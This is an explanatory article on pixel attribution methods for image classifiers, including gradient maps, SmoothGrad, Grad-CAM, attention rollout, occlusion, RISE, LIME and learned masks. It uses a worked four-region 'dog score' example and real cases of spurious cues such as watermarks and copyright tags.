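# Pixel attribution in image classifiers, and training models to use the features people use

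## What a pixel attribution map says about a classifier's decision

Pixel attribution is a family of methods for explaining what an image classifier does with a particular image. A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". An attribution method takes the classifier, one image and one category, and returns a number for each pixel or region, measuring its influence on the output for that category. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map, with colours laid over the image. Researchers use heat maps to check whether a classifier recognises horses by the horse or by something else in the picture. Some also use them during training, to make a classifier rely less on accidental cues such as watermarks and more on the parts of an object that people use to recognise it.

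*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists many names for pixel attribution methods, including sensitivity map, saliency map, feature relevance and feature contribution. Writers often use these names interchangeably, although a pixel's "influence" on the classifier's output can mean several things, and the values assigned to pixels depend on which meaning is used.

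### From pixels to class scores

The input to a classifier is an array of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course in computer vision, starts with images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and a very simple classifier. For each of ten categories, the classifier multiplies every number by a weight specific to that category, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is the class score (or logit), the number a classifier gives a category before any conversion to probabilities. A deep neural network has many layers of weighted sums instead of one, with simple nonlinear steps between them, but it also ends with one score per category.

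The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. With S_c for the score of category c, it is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all categories. If "dog" scores 6 and "cat", the only alternative, scores 4, the probability of "dog" is about 0.88. Now let the cat score fall to 2 while the dog score stays where it was. The probability of "dog" rises to about 0.98, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, met this problem when they generated images to maximise a network's output for one category: the probability can go up because other categories go down. They maximised the class score instead, and it is usually the class score that attribution methods explain.

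The weights are set by training on labelled images, which adjusts them in small steps so that the correct label gets a higher probability. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version Simonyan and colleagues trained on has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. These labels name the object but do not mark which pixels show it.

Two classifier designs dominate the work on attribution. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small windows of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, which produces a "feature map" of where a pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to earlier feature maps, so they combine information from larger areas of the image. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, instead cuts the image into square patches. An image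 of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and includes one extra vector, the class token. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, near and far, and the network computes the class scores from the final class token. A transformer therefore has to learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it trailed comparable CNNs by a few percentage points of accuracy when they trained it on ImageNet alone, and matched or beat them after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

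### Three meanings of influence

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region of one image a number for its influence on one output of the model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the wheelhouse is good evidence for "ship" in some photographs and the sails or the bow are in others, so no single map would work for the whole category.

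The meaning of "influence" remains open. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes the maps as showing areas that "played an important role" in the decision, and that description fits at least three different questions.

**Sensitivity** is how fast the class score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines a sensitivity map through infinitesimal changes made to each pixel independently, holding the others fixed. Simonyan and colleagues interpret the map as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

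A classifier's score can be highly sensitive to a pixel that isn't evidence for the category. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to show the hidden part of the bird would probably raise the "rooster" score, so a sensitivity map can highlight the flowers. Samek and colleagues count this against sensitivity maps because flowers aren't evidence of a rooster. Their objection is fair if someone presents the map as a list of evidence, but highlighting the flowers is correct if the map is meant to show where small changes would raise the score.

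**Removal** measures how the score changes when a whole region is taken out of the image. A classifier's input must have a value for every pixel, so the experimenter fills the gap with grey, black or a blurred copy, for example. This replacement is the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the feature. A deep network's score is a nonlinear function of its input, so the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of a removal.

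**Contribution** is the share of the score that each region accounts for. In many methods, these shares must add up to the score itself or to the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score. The effects of removing individual regions don't have to add up to either, and their sum can be well below the score or above it.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes sensitivity, which is measured in units of output per unit of input, from contribution, which is measured in units of output. Its example is the function Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are 0 and Y is 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so X₁ is more important by sensitivity. But the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1, so X₂ is more important by contribution.

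Similar methods can also disagree. Molnar ran three methods that use gradients (rates of change of the score) on one photograph of a dog with a book. A network had labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two of the maps highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while the third highlighted only the book. Nobody has a correct map to check them against, so the usual standard is faithfulness, meaning how well a map matches what the model relies on. Faithfulness has to be tested, and a plausible-looking map may fail the test.

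Pixel attribution maps are also called saliency maps, but in vision science a saliency map shows which parts of a scene draw people's eyes first. Researchers collect the data by tracking observers' eyes with cameras, so no classifier is needed. A bright cloud may catch the eye without helping anyone name the scene, and people may recognise an animal from a part they never looked at directly. Saying that a network "looks at" a region blurs the distinction between the two kinds of map, as do the attention weights inside a vision transformer. Gomez and Mouchère report that researchers have used the class token's attention weights as an explanation. Such a weight measures how much of a patch's vector goes into a mixture at one layer, which is not enough to answer any of the three questions about the score.

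### A dog score with four regions

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose that its "dog" score depends on four regions of the image, each present (1) or absent (0):

f = 3·min(1, snout + ears) + tail + 2·watermark

The term min(1, snout + ears) equals 1 if the image shows a snout, ears, or both, so either feature is enough for the full 3 points and having both adds nothing. The tail is worth 1 point. The watermark, a photographer's mark that happens to appear on many dog pictures in the training data, is worth 2.

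| Regions present | Dog score f |
|---|---|
| all four | 6 |
| all but the snout | 6 |
| all but the ears | 6 |
| tail and watermark only | 3 |
| all but the tail | 5 |
| all but the watermark | 4 |
| snout only | 3 |
| watermark only | 2 |

Removing the snout and ears together lowers the score from 6 to 3, so half of the score depends on them. Removing only the snout, with everything else present, leaves the score at 6. Fading it slightly also has no effect, because if the snout's value drops to 0.9, snout + ears is 1.9 and the minimum is still 1. The same is true of the ears, so both tests would wrongly indicate that neither region matters. In another photograph, where the dog's ears are out of the frame, those 3 points would depend on the snout alone.

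The same pattern occurs in real networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes white pixels in the centre of an image, each of which may have little effect alone, though deleting several together lowers the score. The paper also proves that the numbers from the attribution methods it compares match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. In the four-region example, the snout and the ears would each need a 0 to match their single removals, but their numbers would have to add up to 3 to match their joint removal. No pair of numbers does both, so any map of this classifier leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on the question the map is meant to answer. The tail and the watermark don't have this problem because their effects add to the rest, so the reasonable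 answers are 1 and 2 whether one asks about removal or contribution.

The watermark is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A faithful map should give it a large number because this classifier relies on it. A map that left the watermark blank would hide this flaw in the classifier.

### Equal accuracy, different features

The watermark example has a real precedent. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of a category above all others. On "horse" it was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network, with no statistically significant difference. But the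 deep network's attribution maps followed the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's output was almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are better evidence than the maps that prompted them, because they show the decision changing and don't rely on the attribution method being accurate.

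The two models scored almost the same on horses, but averaged over all 20 categories, the deep network was well ahead, at 72.12% against 59.99%. The deep network also relied on a spurious cue. For "aeroplane", it had learned to use the strips of padding that pre-processing adds to make photographs square, which were mostly plain blue on aeroplane pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse famous around 1900 for its supposed ability to count. An ordinary test set does not expose it if the test pictures contain the same cue as the training pictures, as they did here. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge did not notice the tags for many years.

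Modern networks with matched accuracy also differ, though more subtly. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, both at 85.5% on ImageNet. On images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, the transformer classified by shape more often than ConvNeXt did. Earlier work with such images had led many researchers to regard convolutional networks as inherently biased toward texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, rather than making cues conflict, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Conflict tests measure which cue a model follows, while suppression tests measure how much its performance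 drops without a cue, so the two sets of results need not contradict each other. Burgert and colleagues also found that reliance varies with architecture and training, and that models for medical images rely on colour while those for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

Attribution maps can help train a classifier when the labels alone don't determine which features it should use. Suppose that every dog photograph in a training set has a watermark and no other photograph does. A classifier could label the whole set correctly using only the watermark or using the snout and ears, so the labels don't favor either approach. An attribution map gives each of these features a score, so training can lower the watermark's score or raise the scores of the snout and ears. Simonyan and colleagues ended their 2013 paper with a similar plan to incorporate saliency maps into learning.

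Whether the plan works depends on which kind of influence the map measures. In the four-region example, a training rule meant to increase sensitivity at the snout would start from a sensitivity of exactly zero, even though the classifier can already give "dog" 3 points from the snout alone.

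## Sensitivity: gradient maps and class activation maps

The zero at the snout is one entry in the classifier's input gradient, which lists how fast a class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. When every region is present, the input gradient of the four-region classifier's dog score is 0 for the snout and ears, 1 for the tail and 2 for the watermark. An input-gradient map arranges these values in the shape of the image. Most of the other methods in this section change one step of this calculation.

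### One backward pass

Simonyan and colleagues began with the linear classifier, in which every pixel has a fixed weight and the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Close to a particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates its score:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Here I is the image written as a single list of numbers, w is the input gradient and b is a constant. The approximation holds only near I₀, and w differs between photographs.

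One way to find w would be to change each number in the image a little and rerun the network each time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this would take more than 150,000 runs. Backpropagation finds all of w in one backward pass. The network first computes its score and stores the intermediate values. The program then works back from the score to the image, and at each layer it multiplies the gradient it has so far by that layer's own rate of change. If a pixel raises some unit at a rate of 2, and that unit raises the dog score at a rate of 3, the pixel raises the score at a rate of 6 along that route. The program adds up the rates from all the routes. Training uses the same procedure to find the gradient for the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the program keeps the gradient for the pixels.

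Most of the convolutional networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its rate of change is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, so the backward pass leaves the gradient unchanged at active units and sets it to 0 at the rest.

Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Dropping the sign hides the difference between positive and negative evidence, so *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* leaves these maps out of its comparison. On ImageNet, though, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright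 background a negative one, although both are equally good examples of a ball. The sign shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the class score, which is often of little interest.

The maps tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program must draw a box around each object it names. Their network was trained only on category labels, and its error was 46.4% with five guesses allowed per image. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' result also depended partly on a colour-segmentation program. They expected the gradient to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the top 5% of pixels as a seed and had the program expand the region by colour.

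### Saturation

A function saturates when increasing its input no longer changes its output. In the four-region classifier, the term 3·min(1, snout + ears) saturates once snout and ears add up to 1, so both have a gradient of 0 when both are present. Smilkov and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a feature has a strong effect overall but a small derivative locally.

In another photograph, the ears are out of the frame and the snout is slightly faint, with a value of 0.9. The gradient at the snout is 3. It is also 3 where the ears would be, because adding ears would raise the score just as fast. So for the same classifier, the gradient at the snout can be 0 in one photograph and 3 in another, and a missing part can have a high gradient. A zero on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores a region.

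This matters for training because a network can lower its gradient at a watermark while still relying on the watermark. For example, if 2·min(1, 5·watermark) replaces the term 2·watermark, the gradient at a fully visible watermark falls from 2 to 0, but deleting the watermark still lowers the score by 2 points.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel itself:

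R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i.

Multiplying the gradient by the input was first proposed to make maps sharper. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a better justification, using a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person puts 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 euros of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions instead of the sensitivities, and for a linear model the result is exact.

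For a deep network, multiplying the gradient by the input gives only a rough answer, because the gradient still comes from a single point. In the photograph with the faint snout and no ears, the product is 2.7 for the snout and 0 for the missing ears, which is an improvement on the gradient alone, which is 3 for both. With all four regions present, the product is still 0 for both the snout and the ears because the score is saturated. Integrated gradients, one of the methods for sharing out the score, handles saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image.

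The multiplication also gives any pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0, whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks instead receive shifted pixel values. Hegazy's online textbook chapter, *Deep Learning Interpretability*, gives a range of roughly −2.1 to 2.6 for the usual ImageNet pre-processing. In that range 0 is a mid-tone, so mid-tone pixels disappear from the map. Some of the map's sharpness also comes from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge there can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

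### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. The network may depend on those scattered pixels, in which case the speckle is accurate. Or saturation may have removed important regions from the map, leaving unimportant ones to stand out. Smilkov and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump whenever a unit switches on or off, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the gradient smooth.

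To check, they added a trace of random noise to an image in small steps and tracked the gradients for one pixel's three colour values. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the sequence correctly. But the pixel's gradients changed a great deal, even as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image.

If the value at any one point is partly an accident, an average over nearby points should be more informative. SmoothGrad makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages them:

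M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ M_c(x + gᵢ), for i = 1 to n,

where M_c is the original map for category c and each gᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. On a random sample of 200 images, they judged the result consistently more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients.

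They made that judgement by eye, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies. A cleaner picture of the gazelle doesn't settle that question. SmoothGrad measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image, which is a reasonable quantity but different from sensitivity at the image itself. It also does little for saturation. In the four-region example with noise of 20%, snout and ears together fall below 1 in about one copy in 5,000, so both averages stay very close to zero.

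Later work has looked at the noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. Some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the range an image can have, where the network's gradient has no bearing on real photographs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures this effect by the probability of leaving the range, which it reports to be as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) places SmoothGrad in a family of methods that add random noise to make gradient maps less noisy. NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad perturbs both.

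Training can also smooth the network itself. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that SmoothGrad improved them further. As a next step, they suggested penalising large partial derivatives during training, or large differences between neighbouring ones. Like explanation-constrained training, such a penalty acts on the model's input gradient, but it does not depend on where in the image the gradient is large.

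### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the rule at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient where the unit was inactive in the forward pass. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from above is negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two procedures are otherwise equivalent. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined both rules, so that a value passes only if the unit was active and the arriving gradient is positive. Four units are enough to show the difference:

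| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 5 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient arriving from above | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passed on by backpropagation | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out on the final map only if some path connects it to the output through units that are all active and have positive derivatives. Most pixels have no such path, so the map shows clean outlines on an empty background.

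The values guided backpropagation produces no longer measure sensitivity. Springenberg and colleagues state that the method does not compute a true gradient. Suppose that a pixel suppresses a unit that in turn suppresses the dog score. Brightening the pixel raises the score, and the ordinary gradient is positive because it is the product of two negatives. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient at the unit, so the pixel gets no credit through that unit.

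The maps also depend little on the category. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly identical "cat" and "dog" maps. The paper also reports a test in which 43 people saw a map for one of two labelled objects in a photograph and had to name that object. With guided backpropagation they were right 44.44% of the time, no better than guessing between two answers. Guided backpropagation also fails tests that check whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised.

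### Class activation maps

Convolutional networks offer a way round the speckle. The units in their last convolutional layer respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and still have positions in the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses that layer, in networks with a particular ending: the network averages each final feature map to a single number, multiplies the averages by weights specific to the category, and adds them up. With A^k_ij for the activation of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z for the number of cells, the score is

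S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A^k_ij.

Because the sums can be reordered, each cell has its own share, (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij, and the shares add up to the score, apart from any constant in it. CAM therefore measures each cell's contribution exactly, but only for cells of the last layer. Some networks lack this ending, and adding it requires retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, modifying VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, in this way raised its classification error by about 3 percentage points.

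Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, avoids the retraining by using gradients where CAM uses weights. It begins with the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, which takes only part of a backward pass. Averaging these gradients over a feature map gives that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with 0:

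L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij).

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation.

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their activations are 2 and 1 has a total of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which is the value the heat map shows. In a cell where the activations are 0.2 and 1, the total is −0.1 and the map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the regions whose removal should make the network more confident.

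For VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 image. Interpolation softens the edges without adding detail. A dog's eye and snout may share a cell, and so may a small watermark and the grass behind it. Each activation also depends on an area wider than its own square, so the pixels under a highlighted cell may not be the ones responsible for its high value. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM easily locates a tiger cat, but the map is too coarse to show why the network predicted that kind of cat. Multiplying the map by a guided backpropagation map brings out the stripes and pointed ears. Participants in the naming test were right 61.23% of the time with the combined map, but its fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation and has all the faults of that method.

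The coarse grid is good enough for locating whole objects. With VGG-16 and one guess per image, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for boxes made from input gradients. Grad-CAM can also expose a spurious cue if the cue is large. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses with 250 images of each from a search engine, and it scored 82% on a test set. The Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. Counting the training images and retraining the network confirmed this. In the original images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

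Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. If separate feature maps in the four-region classifier detected the snout and the ears, both would have a weight of 0 when both features were present. Averaging the gradients loses information too, since a feature map that raises the score in one corner and lowers it in another can have a weight near 0. In the greyhound example from *Saliency Maps*, Grad-CAM produced the map that highlighted only the book.

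### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but each of its layers computes attention weights that look like a ready-made heat map. Every vector produces a "query" and a "key", two shorter lists of numbers, and the weight that one vector gives another grows with the match between its query and the other's key. With the queries and keys stacked into matrices Q and K, and d for their length, the weights are

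A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1. For 196 patches and a class token, A has 197 rows and columns, and each layer has several such matrices, one per head. The class token's row contains one weight per patch, and these weights form a 14 by 14 grid. Hegazy points out that computing this grid needs no backward pass.

By the last layer, however, the vector at a patch's position already contains material from other patches. Attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to its origins. It averages the heads in each layer and combines the result with the identity matrix I, because a transformer also carries each vector past the attention step unchanged. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

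R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, where Ã = ½(A + I).

The class token's row of R is the map. Suppose a model has two layers, and in the second the class token's attention weights are 0.8 for the snout patch and 0.2 for the watermark patch. Averaging with I halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.1, and the class token keeps half of its own vector. Suppose the first layer, after the same averaging, made the snout patch's vector half snout and half watermark and left the other vectors unchanged. The second layer's attention weights favour the snout, but rollout gives the snout 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the watermark 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3.

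Even so, a rollout map is not an attribution map. The calculation doesn't use a class score, so the map for "dog" is the same as the map for "cat". All its values are positive, so it can't show evidence against a category. It also leaves out the content of the vectors and the other processing in each layer. For example, a patch with an attention weight of 0.9 might carry a vector that would add 0.1 points to the dog score at full weight, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 carries one that would add 5. The first patch then adds 0.09 points and the second adds 0.5, even though the first has the larger weight.

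Gradient methods produce a map for a specific class. The input gradient needs no adjustment, because backpropagation works through a transformer as it does through a convolutional network. Grad-CAM can treat the patch vectors of one layer as a 14 by 14 grid, with each coordinate of the vectors serving as a feature map. In a model that scores only the final class token, the patch vectors leaving the last layer have no effect on the score and their gradients are all 0, so the grid must come from an earlier point. Another approach multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, discards the negative products and combines the layers much as rollout does. The resulting map differs between "dog" and "cat", but it depends on local slopes and can miss a saturated feature, as other gradient methods can.

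*When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw, describes an alternative model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. In this model, a small additional network translates the vector for each patch into concepts with short, readable labels. A label such as "snout" would describe what the vector encodes, which neither a gradient nor an attention weight can do. A researcher would still have to measure how much the dog score depends on that patch.

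## Removal: hiding parts of the image and watching the score

The most direct way to measure how much a score depends on a patch is to hide the patch and run the classifier again. The experimenter has to decide which parts to hide together and what to put in their place, and both choices affect the map.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square and recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct category. They repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered every part of the image. Plotting the fall in probability, or in the class score, at each position gives an occlusion map.

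The experiment covered part of each image with a square to test whether the network recognised the object or its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. For most other positions of the square, the prediction stayed the same. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel had the largest effect on the output. Strong activity inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the decision depends on.

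Occlusion runs the classifier once for each position of the patch that hides part of the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

In the four-region example, hiding the snout or the ears alone doesn't change the score, hiding the tail lowers it by 1 point, and hiding the watermark lowers it by 2, but hiding the snout and ears together lowers it by 3. An occlusion map made with a small square would rank the watermark highest and leave the dog's head blank, while a square large enough to cover the head would rank the head highest. A drop of 0 shows only that the classifier can do without a region when everything else is visible. Animals have two eyes, two ears and usually several visible legs, so single removals can easily understate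 how much a classifier relies on such parts. Single removals can also overstate it. If the 3 points depended on both the snout and the ears being visible, hiding either one would lower the score by 3, and the two drops would add up to 6.

Hiding every group of regions would reveal these interactions. Four regions have 16 combinations, but the 196 patches of a vision transformer have about 10⁵⁹, so practical methods test a sample of the combinations or search for a useful one.

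### Random masks and linear fits

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once, at random. The program draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, makes each cell visible with probability ½, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and records the score. After N masks, the value for pixel p is

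R(p) = 1/(N·E[M]) · Σᵢ S_c(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p),

where Mᵢ(p) is the visibility of the pixel under mask i, E[M] is the average visibility and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. Apart from the soft edges, this is an estimate of the average score over the masks that leave p visible. The Bubbles experiments in vision science use similar masks with human observers.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse cells because masking pixels independently can make the score jump erratically and leaves too many combinations to sample. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that masking isolated pixels lowers a score partly because the image looks odd, apart from the effect of any information removed.

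RISE used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Some of the published maps still have visible background noise. In one clear case, ResNet-50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

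LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides random combinations, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for images. A segmentation program first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear model g that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. The fit minimises

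Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for altered image z. The weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original. LIME keeps only a limited number of superpixels, and the coefficient of each one is its attribution.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the LIME software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes on 2016 hardware to explain one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) stresses that the segmentation is also a choice. If a superpixel contains both a watermark and some grass, LIME can only give them a joint value.

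For the four-region classifier, these methods give the following values if every combination is equally likely and, for LIME, equally weighted. The LIME values come from a linear model with a constant term. The last row is for a patch of grass that the classifier ignores.

| Region | Drop when hidden alone | RISE value | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| snout | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| ears | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
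| tail | 1 | 4.25 | 1 |
| watermark | 2 | 4.75 | 2 |
| grass | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |

Random combinations reveal the snout and ears because some masks hide one and leave the other visible. The grass has a RISE value of 3.75 because that is the average score over all masks, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative. LIME splits the 3 points equally between the snout and ears, but this depends on the weighting. If π falls steeply with distance, the fit depends almost entirely on the original image and the images with one region hidden, and the coefficients approach the occlusion values of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Shapley values also average over combinations, but they replace this adjustable weighting with a fixed rule.

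A linear model can't represent every reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a decision that no set of visible superpixels would explain. They add that LIME can report, along with the map, how well its linear model fits the sampled scores.

LIME can help people notice a large spurious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that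 attribution maps in general also help when the bias is simple, but are ineffective in complex cases.

### Learned masks

Instead of sampling masks, a program can search for the smallest one that destroys the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a visibility m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (untouched), and adjust these values by gradient descent to minimise

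λ₁·Σ(1 − m) + λ₂·(roughness of m) + S_c(image altered by m).

The first term penalizes each deleted pixel, the second penalizes ragged masks, and the third is the classifier's softmax output for the category. The search took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The paper also describes the reverse search, which looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score.

These two searches treat redundant features differently. Suppose that each region deleted or kept adds a penalty of 1.2 points in the four-region example. The best set to delete is then the snout, ears and watermark. The best set to keep is the watermark with either the snout or the ears, and the choice between those two is arbitrary. The result also depends on where the search starts. With everything visible, the gradients at the snout and ears are 0, so a local search would not delete either. Fong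 and Vedaldi start with a circular mask that suppresses 99% of the score. If the starting mask hid both the snout and the ears, the search would keep them hidden.

The user has to choose how heavily to penalize deletion. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a later method called extremal perturbations avoids this choice by fixing the mask's area and searching for the mask of that size with the largest effect.

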